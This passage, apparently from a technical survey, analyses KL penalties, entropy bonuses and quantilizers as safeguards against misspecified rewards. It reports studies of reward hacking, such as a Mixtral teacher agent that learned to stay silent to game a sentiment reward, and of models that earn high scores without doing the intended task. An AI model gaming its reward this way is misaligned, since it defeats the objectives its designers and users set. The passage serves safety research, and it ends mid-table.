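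A navigation task shows why adding noise to a deterministic policy is a poor substitute for a soft policy. The agent had to pass close to costly regions before reaching open space, where Eysenbach and Levine later added an obstacle. The soft policy was precise near the costly regions and more random beyond them, and it often got round the obstacle. A deterministic policy with constant noise could also get round it, but then it also strayed into the costly regions.

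The test with adversarial rewards scored the soft agent on something very close to what it had trained to maximize. At λ = 1, the worst reward for a policy π is r − log π, whose average under π is the maximum entropy objective. The result therefore confirms that the algorithm works, but it is not independent evidence of robustness to mistakes in a reward.

### Large obstacles and bad luck

Ashlag and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus for actions usually makes an agent vary its movements around one main path, so a large obstacle on that path can still make it fail. They compared this bonus with one for state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visits are spread across states. The state-entropy bonus rewards the agent for taking several different routes.

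They trained agents to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid and then changed the grid. Each method used the largest bonus that lowered performance on the original grid by less than 5%. Each result came from 25 training runs.

- When a large wall blocked part of the grid, the agents with a state-entropy bonus clearly did best.
- When small obstacles were scattered everywhere, both bonuses helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage.
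- When the goal moved to a random place, action entropy helped and state entropy helped more.

State entropy also did better in a puck-pushing task with a wall in front of the goal. Eysenbach and Levine had found action entropy effective in a similar task, but the two results are hard to compare because the training algorithms and bonus sizes differed. The agents with a state-entropy bonus also received some action entropy to stabilize training, so the experiment measures what state entropy adds to action entropy. The advantage disappears if the agent estimates its state entropy from too few trial runs. With only one run, it can score well by following a single long path that visits many states, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

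Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no penalty depending only on the policy and the original dynamics can equal the loss from worst-case dynamics. If the reward is the same in every state, changing the dynamics does no harm, so the correct penalty is zero for every policy. An entropy penalty doesn't depend on the rewards and is generally not zero. Such a penalty could still give a useful bound on the loss, but entropy can't be a complete solution to uncertain dynamics.

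Another of their theorems concerns bad luck in a world that the agent understands correctly. For any temperature and any chosen amount, there are tasks in which an entropy bonus lowers the average of the worst outcomes by that amount. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 12.2 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The second averages 0.98, so an agent that maximizes expected reward never takes it. At λ = 1 the soft agent takes it almost half the time and loses 100 in about one episode in 20. The entropy bonus spreads probability over actions with similar average rewards, regardless of their risk.

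Zhang and colleagues found that the large coefficients that gave the most protection also hurt performance on tasks that need precision. Neither of Eysenbach and Levine's theorems directly addresses another kind of disturbance, noise in an agent's observations. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this noise and describes the reasons for the robustness of soft policies as "not yet well understood".

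### A reward that leaves something out

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that their theorem about rewards may be useful when the reward is misspecified. Brekelmans and colleagues think the adversarial reading is relevant to rewards learned from human preferences, because a designer could turn uncertainty about the reward into a penalty. This is reasonable if the designer knows roughly how large the errors are and sets λ and Q to match. But soft actor-critic sets λ to meet a target entropy, which has no connection with how wrong the reward might be.

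A proxy reward that omits something important can be wrong by any amount, and designers who have overlooked a harm can't include it in the adversary's budget. The soft policy is still maximin for a large enough budget, but the guarantee may then be too low to be useful. This is most likely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, so that it greatly overrates a few actions.

Harms that the reward omits may also affect many of the best-rated actions at once. In the obstacle tests, variety helped because the goal stayed the same and some of the agent's routes still reached it. Suppose instead that the back street and the track both pass a school, and that the commuter's reward counts only minutes. Varying her choice between them does not reduce the children's exposure to her traffic. By habit she passes the school on 10 mornings in 100. At λ = 1, she passes it on 33 if her reference is habit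 and on 96 if it is uniform.

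## The penalty as a tie to trusted behaviour: KL to a base policy and mild optimization

The commuter's reward ignores the school, but her habits mostly keep her away from it. If she once decided to avoid driving past the children and has since forgotten why, her habits contain information that her reward lacks. A penalty for departing from those habits preserves some of that information, which a uniform reference would not contain. This is the argument for using a trusted base policy, a reference chosen because people already accept its behaviour. The agent uses the reward to improve on that behaviour while staying close to it.

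Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the underlying assumption precisely. The designer's true objective is the proxy reward U plus an unspecified term, I. The designer needn't know I, but the demonstrators must do tolerably well on it, so that its average under the base policy is at least −k for some k. The demonstrations must therefore reflect anything that matters but is missing from the reward.

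### From melodies to human preferences

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used a trained model of sequences as the reference. They trained a neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then wrote a reward based on rules of composition, such as staying in key, and trained a copy of the network to maximize it, with a KL penalty for departing from the original. They took the method from the KL control of Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik, though Rawlik had used the agent's own previous policy as the reference. They combined the trained model with the reward because musical data can't teach everything and handwritten rewards often "cannot be fully trusted".

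At λ = 0.5, the repetition almost disappeared. The original network typically assigned a probability of 0.026 to the notes played by a model trained on the reward alone, about the same as for a random choice among the 38 possible actions. The penalized models stayed closer to the songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network. But the listeners did not compare them with the reward-only model's melodies, so the test shows that the rules helped but not how much the penalty contributed.

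Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the handwritten rules with human judgement. Their procedure has three steps.

1. A base model, here a version of GPT-2, writes four continuations of a passage, and a person picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. A copy of the base model trains with PPO to maximize r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], where x is the passage, y the continuation, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the base.

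The last term is the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues used for three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It also preserves the base model's coherence and relevance, which the team relied on because the human judges rated only style. An entropy bonus alone could serve the first purpose, but the other two need a base model that already writes sensible text.

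After the new model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the base's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The team adjusted λ during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. Ten nats is a large divergence for a continuation of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). A policy that picked at random from the best 1 in 22,000 of the base's continuations would have the same divergence.

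This became the standard objective for training language models on human preferences, and ChatGPT is its best-known product. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base policy. That may no longer be true, because some recent training methods drop the penalty. Researchers still build on the objective, including in *GIFT* and several other papers from 2026. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to agents built on models that the researcher can query but not retrain.

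### Why the divergence runs from the policy to the base

KL divergence is asymmetric, so the designer has to choose a direction. The usual penalty is KL(P||Q), where P is the model's policy and Q is the base policy. Suppose that, half of the time, a language model with access to a computer deletes files without asking. The table shows how far this takes it from the base, depending on how often the base does the same. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event.

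| How often the base deletes files without asking | KL(P\|\|Q) | KL(Q\|\|P) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 time in a million | 6.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Never | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Only KL(P||Q) grows without limit as an action the model takes becomes rarer under the base, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider it the better choice for safety. The reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), is infinite when the model never does something that the base sometimes does, so a designer who used it could not train a model to stop swearing altogether if the base ever swears. KL(P||Q) is also convenient because the training program can subtract each text's log ratio directly from its reward.

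However, the penalty grows slowly as the model makes a rare action more likely. If the base deletes files one time in a million and the model does so one time in a hundred, the divergence can be as low as 0.08 nats. A divergence of 10 nats allows the model to raise the probability of the same action from one in a million to about 76%. Cohen and colleagues write that outcomes unlikely under the base "remain very unlikely", but this holds only if the divergence is small compared with the negative logarithm of their probability under the base, which is 13.8 nats here.

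### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) write in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that few people understood why the penalty was there. Without it, they explain, the distribution collapses, because the policy with the highest expected reward writes the single highest-reward text every time. Suppose the base policy tells one joke, with reward 0.99, 10% of the time and another, with reward 1, 0.1% of the time. A reward maximizer tells only the second joke, while the Gibbs policy at λ = 0.25 still tells the first 96 times as often.

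Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent the collapse. The model would still repeat a single output, such as one joke, which becomes tiresome however good it is. Researchers had already seen reward training make text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarization, dialogue and code. Korbak and colleagues concede that a translation system may need to produce only the best output, but argue that a full distribution can also be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

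An entropy bonus would also prevent collapse, so the need to prevent collapse doesn't by itself justify a trusted base. The base is needed for fluency. A uniform reference over all strings of words puts almost all of its probability on gibberish, so the reward would have to supply all the information about language that the base already contains.

In the Bayesian reading, the base is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence and the Gibbs policy G is the posterior. Training minimizes KL(P||G) over policies P, which is variational inference, as in Levine's framework. Exact inference's optimism about luck does not arise when a model only writes text, because each new state is the text so far plus the word just chosen. It returns when an agent receives replies from users or websites, so the designer must then hold the environment fixed, as Levine did. *Agentic Monte Carlo* repeats the proof of equivalence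 for whole sequences of states.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that never swears but otherwise behaves like the base model, which swears in 2% of its replies. The target is the base model's distribution conditioned on not swearing, in which every clean reply becomes 1/0.98 times as likely. The company can reach this target by training the model or by discarding any of the base model's replies that contain a swear word. If the result is bad, the company can ask separately whether it chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly.

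They also argue that the method succeeds because of the divergence rather than reward maximization. Maximizing reward without the divergence ruins the model, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence from the target and is not reinforcement learning, gives comparable results. This is good evidence that the target matters more than the algorithm. The target still includes the reward, though, so the posterior will be bad if the reward is bad.

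They acknowledge that the Bayesian reading does not explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. A possible explanation comes from the simple case where the rewards of the base policy's texts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The Gibbs policy at temperature λ then gains σ²/λ in average reward over the base and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) from it, so the gain is exactly σ√(2 KL). This would explain the experiments if the model passes close to a series of Gibbs policies as it trains.

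The reading also gives little guidance on the choice of λ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the strength of the penalty as the strength of the update, with a strong penalty meaning a modest update, but this doesn't determine what λ should be. It also reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a chosen divergence. In practice, training may not reach the posterior. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the best possible ones after two million samples, although longer training closed most of it.

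### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

AI safety researchers arrived at a trusted reference by another route, out of concern that a capable system might pursue an incomplete goal too hard. Taylor and colleagues (2016) included the remedy, mild optimization, in a list of eight open problems. It means designing systems to try only as hard as they need to. A system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might otherwise devote every available resource to making sure that there are 1,000. Many present systems optimize mildly only because they lack the ability to do more, and designers can rely on this less as systems improve. Chess programs that search fewer moves ahead to give human players a chance are a deliberate but improvised example of mild optimization.

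In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested Simon's satisficing, which means accepting a plan that is good enough, as a solution. But he acknowledged that an extreme plan can also be good enough. A system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability might first think of making as many as physically possible, and that plan would meet the threshold. The threshold leaves open which plans the agent considers first, but in Ortega's model of deliberation the reference distribution determines this.

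Taylor's quantilizer adds such a reference. It ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions it retains. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests a base that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action the base might take. It divides the base's probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base. With q = 0.1 and habit as the base, the commuter takes the back street on 90% of mornings and the track on 10%.

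This cap on likelihood also limits harm. Suppose each action has an unknown, non-negative harm, and the average harm under the base policy is k. The quantilizer's average harm is then at most k/q, which is ten times the base's for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The commuter reaches the tenfold limit, because she passed the school on 10% of mornings by habit and now passes it every day. The guarantee is useful only for harms that are rare under the base policy.

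Taylor justifies the design by imagining an adversary who chooses the harms after seeing the agent's policy. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the harm on the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. The worst case is therefore k times that factor, and the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that keep the factor below 1/q. Unlike the adversary behind the KL penalty in the previous section, this one doesn't have to offset each cut in reward with an increase elsewhere. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* regards the optimality theorem as the real contribution, more than the idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the harms except that they aren't negative.

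Carey shows how the guarantees depend on that last condition. If the proxy can overstate an action's true value without limit but can understate it only by a limited amount, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If both errors can be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the proxy can understate the value without limit but can overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

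Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers beat reward-maximizing agents on the true score in all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Learning from a limited number of demonstrations adds errors that the theorems don't cover.

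Others have extended the idea to decisions with many steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that finds the best such policy about as efficiently as ordinary optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores every state and then settles in one chosen at random from those with high observed reward. It loses little on average if the observed reward is corrupt in only a small fraction of states.

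### How much likelier the Gibbs policy can make an action

The Gibbs policy has a similar cap when rewards are bounded. Writing V for the soft value λ log Z, the definition of the policy gives

G(x)/Q(x) = exp([U(x) − V]/λ).

The soft value lies between the lowest and highest rewards. If the rewards span a range R, then U(x) − V is at most R, and

G(x) ≤ exp(R/λ) Q(x).

With R = 1 and λ = 0.25, no action becomes more than exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as under the base policy. Average harm is then at most 55 times the base policy's, the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.018. The commuter's rewards span three minutes, so at λ = 1 her cap is 20, and the track becomes 15 times as likely. At λ = 1/3 the cap is about 8,100, which does not restrict an action she already takes 1% of the time.

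The Gibbs policy usually stays well below its cap. Suppose the scores of the base's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Average score | KL from base | Largest rise in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibbs, λ = 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 4.1 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.6 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.245 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 4.1 times |

The Gibbs policy has a higher average score than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence from the base policy, but the quantilizer scores higher when both have the same limit on how many times more likely they can make any action than the base policy does. A designer who wants to limit harms of unknown size and location should therefore prefer the quantilizer, provided its assumptions hold. The Gibbs policy is the better choice if the divergence itself matters, as it does when it measures control effort.

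Both caps multiply over repeated decisions. Over ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward has a range of 10, so at λ = 0.25 the cap for the whole trajectory is exp(40), more than 10¹⁷. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 separately at each of ten steps has a cap of 10¹⁰. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Language-model training avoids this multiplication when the reward is one score for a complete text, because the text then counts as a single decision. But typical temperatures can still make the cap useless. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the base's texts, and used λ = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At the optimum, if one text scores a standard deviation higher than another, its odds relative to the other are 22,000 times what they were under the base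 in the first case, and 3 × 10¹⁴ times in the second. These factors are too large to meaningfully limit how much likelier a text could become, so something else kept those models near the base.

### A harmless reference

Safety researchers took the formula from KL control, by way of work on music generation. From work on inference and satisficing they took the idea of getting good behaviour by sampling from a reference and keeping the better samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this idea to language models by building a quantilizer from a conditioned generative model, which amounts to the swearing filter with a threshold on reward. Both λ and q set how far the policy moves from imitation towards full optimization. The researchers added a reference chosen for its harmlessness, which Todorov's theory does not require of the passive dynamics, and made bounding harm the purpose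 of the construction.

The addition makes the theory depend on finding a suitable base distribution. Taylor explains that this is difficult because a random action from the base must be safe, while a random action from its best 1% must be likely to solve the task. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such distributions would come from, and warns that optimizing harder seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

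A bound on harm requires a base policy that designers trust to be harmless, and a language model trained on human text may not qualify. It approximates the distribution of what people would write, so designers can trust it to write fluently, but people also write insults and lies. Korbak and colleagues give offensiveness and dishonesty as reasons for fine-tuning these models.

Sources also disagree about whether a quantilizer would turn itself into a maximizer or build one. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, says it has less reason to do so than a satisficer. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself. The likelihood cap settles part of the dispute. If people almost never build maximizers, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely do so either, but the cap gives little protection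 if building powerful optimizers is common under the base policy.

The cap also limits benefits. Arbital points out that a quantilizer will tend to fail to reach good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. For example, if the base policy would find a cure for some disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most one time in ten million, however large the reward for the cure.

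## Does the penalty contain a flawed objective?

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any action can become, so a harm that is rare under the base policy stays fairly rare. A limit on KL divergence can let the same harm become much more common. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the base policy does will cause the disaster at most one time in 10,000. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 5 nats from the base policy can cause it about 41% of the time.

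### A rare disaster within five nats

To check this figure, divide everything the agent might do into two outcomes, disaster and no disaster. Let p be the probability of disaster under the base and a its probability under the new policy. The divergence is smallest when the new policy keeps everything else in proportion, and it is then

KL = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a = 0.41, the first term is 5.30 and the second is −0.31, for a total of 4.99 nats. The disaster has become 410,000 times as likely, but the first term uses the logarithm of that factor, only 12.9, multiplied by the disaster's new probability, 0.41.

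The same formula shows that a can never exceed (KL + log 2)/log(1/p). This bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so a safer base helps little. If the base caused the disaster once in a billion times, a limit of 5 nats would still allow it 27% of the time. For a base that causes it once in a million times, the hundredfold cap guarantees a rate of at most one in 10,000. To guarantee the same with a limit on the divergence, the designer would have to set it at about 0.0004 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained their models to between 6 and 10 nats.

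These figures are worst cases. An agent would use all 5 nats on the disaster only if the disaster brought more proxy reward than any other use of them. Whether the penalty contains a flawed objective therefore depends on how the proxy differs from the true objective and on what the base policy does in the situations the agent meets.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Their results depend on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

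"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the base policy. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy score above the target.

If the base policy's scores follow a Pareto distribution in which the probability of a score above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, it scores above 10,000 once in 100 million times. A new policy that does so once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average score about 20 higher, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.001 × log(100,000) − 0.001, or about 0.01 nats. If the base policy's scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

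| Probability moved | To scores above | Rise in average score | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.0002 |

The score rises without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. Raising the temperature λ doesn't help, because the sum Z in the Gibbs policy is infinite at every λ. The penalized problem therefore has no best policy, so the training process determines which policy the agent ends up with.

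If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base has nearly the same average utility as the base, so all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because in the theorem optimization achieves nothing rather than causing a disaster.

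Methods that don't use KL divergence can have the same problem. Suppose an agent picks at random among the base's outputs that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail, the average utility of the chosen outputs returns to that of the base as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from high utility. A quantilizer with a very small q would lose its benefits in the same way, although its cap on harm would still hold.

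### Light tails and what the reward models showed

The result is very different when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility. The weight in the Gibbs policy then splits into two factors:

exp(U/λ) = exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ).

Because V and X are independent under the base, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the agent obtains the same true utility as if it had optimized V itself at that temperature. If V has no upper bound, its average grows without limit as λ falls, provided the tails are light enough for Z to stay finite.

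Some of the divergence still goes into raising the error. Suppose the utility V and the error X are normal with variances of 1 and 4. At λ = 0.5, the average of V rises by 2 and that of X by 8, for a divergence of 10 nats. Without the error, the same divergence would have raised V by 4.5. The designer gets less than half of the possible gain, and the proxy rises by five times as much as utility does, but more optimization still produces more utility.

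To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but those scores are weak evidence about a model that writes sensible text.

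They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. Keeping only the chatbot's better outputs would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the paper acknowledges its limits. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. And the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of utility. In one of the paper's examples, the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for outputs of ordinary quality and zero for all others. Selecting for very high scores then picks out ordinary outputs. Kwa and his co-authors conclude that the KL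 penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked.

### A base that is itself an imitation

So far the base policy has been one that people trust. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate a trusted policy, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakens the penalty further.

Suppose a car learns to drive by imitating a commuter on mornings without snow. On the first snowy morning, its model of her assigns a 5% probability to driving along the footpath. If the proxy reward favours the footpath, the car can take it every time with a divergence from the model of log 20, or 3.0 nats. The divergence from her real policy would be infinite, because she would never drive there.

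Better training wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. Training reduces KL(demonstrator||imitator), the divergence of the commuter from her model, and the footpath adds only 0.05 nats to that. The penalty limits KL(agent||imitator). Safety depends on KL(agent||demonstrator), which can be arbitrarily large even when the other two divergences are small.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program for predicting people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For each program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to pursuing the proxy reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so if the longer program has Δ extra bits, its weight stays at least 2^−Δ times that of the shorter one.

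When the event occurs, the agent can follow the longer program for a total divergence of about Δ bits, no matter how long it acts. For Δ = 20, that is about 14 nats. Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the search for a good policy, so it is small when these are simple. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the theory implies that this is extremely slow.

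They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, the base model gave further silence a high probability. The teacher therefore used most of its budget on the first few replies and very little afterwards. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A language model judge preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

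If the agent playing the teacher is silent almost all the time and stays within 10 nats of the base model, the base model must produce that behavior in more than about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore their students that often. If they are right, the agent's behavior was much further from that of real teachers than from that of the base model. In longer conversations the agent was silent for at least as large a share of the time, even though the divergence per token was lower, so designers should look at the total divergence rather than the per-token average.

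The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer its base policy into a simple pattern for a small one-time penalty. It doesn't show that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general. The outcome was also bad but not catastrophic, and the theorem applies to an imitator that nobody could build.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is reasonably plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If one model of the commuter gives the main road 95% and the footpath 5%, and another gives the main road 100%, the imitator gives the main road 95% and the footpath 0%. With the remaining 5% probability, it asks a person for help. As long as the plausible models include the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does, so any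 limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from her.

The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so the proposal remains untested. Even a working version would restore only the guarantee that a perfectly known base provides. If the demonstrator causes a disaster once in a million times, a KL divergence of 5 nats from her policy still allows the agent to cause one 41% of the time.

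### Measurements of overoptimization

The theorems don't establish how much harm ordinary proxies do at ordinary divergences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of texts labelled by this "gold" model, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

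They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n texts and the proxy picks one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted

best-of-n: d(α − βd), and reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the whole gain disappears at 4 times the divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The first formula also passed a real test, since the team chose it from data up to 6 nats and it correctly predicted the results up to 10. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak.

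In these experiments, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and his co-authors caution that this could depend on their training settings, but more recent work supports this result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, a 2026 study of language models trained against automated judges, values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking, meaning that the model earned high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

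Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Policies with the same divergence can also differ in how likely they make rare disasters. Best-of-n makes any text at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. With n = 403, its divergence is 5 nats, and it would produce the one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.04% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence may produce it a thousand times as often.

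How far can one safely optimize with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons, the true gain is at most

σ√(2 min[KL, log(1 + 2pM)]),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats, and doubling the attainable gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

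They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They selected and reweighted texts from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the formula on trained policies or human labels. The theory also assumes there are no heavy tails, which would do the most damage.

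*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the square-root law. It shows that the Gibbs policy's gain in the reward it optimizes is exactly λ[KL(G||Q) + KL(Q||G)]. For normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root law, so the dispute is only about other distributions. The paper also proves that errors in the proxy reward do more harm as λ falls, and that averaging several reward models reduces the harm.

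A penalty can also preserve faults already in the base. If two outputs earn the same reward, the Gibbs policy keeps them in the proportion they had under the base, even if one is a real solution and the other a trick that passes the test without solving the problem. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training happened to suppress the tricks. A penalty with λ = 0.3 brought them back to the base's proportion, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Some developers now omit the penalty, including the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

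### Bounded rewards, early stopping and stronger divergences

Defenders of the penalty can reply that these failures come from using it badly. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail and restores the cap from the previous section. If rewards span a range R, no action becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely. A hundredfold cap requires λ to be at least 0.22R.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each output. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average does not solve the problem. Bounding can also introduce a new error, because a share-trading agent with a clipped reward receives the same reward whether it loses a little or everything.

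Early stopping needs no new mathematics, but the designer has to know when to stop and can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall. Updating the proxy postpones the fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to inspect outputs during training and write penalties for bad habits that the proxy seems to reward. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before performance declined.

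A more fundamental change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P||Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1,

which depends on the likelihood ratio itself and not its logarithm. The policy that causes the disaster 41% of the time has a KL divergence of 5 from the base and a chi-squared divergence of about 170,000. A chi-squared limit of 5 would keep the disaster below 0.3%.

Chi-squared also limits the rise in the average score for many heavy tails. The rise is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the base. This bound requires only that σ be finite, which is true for a tail of 1/t³ but narrowly fails for the 1/t² tail in the example above.

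*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two divergences in one penalty. The best policy then raises an action's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/λ, instead of exp(R/λ). For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, this lowers the cap from about 485 million to about 21.

Their example has four actions. The base policy takes a safe action, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare actions each have probability 1/(2n), and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. The remaining action also has reward 0. The training data may contain neither rare action, in which case the reward model can confuse them. Suppose n = 1,000 and the reward model has confused the two.

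| Penalty | Safe action | Overrated rare action | Other worthless action |
|---|---|---|---|
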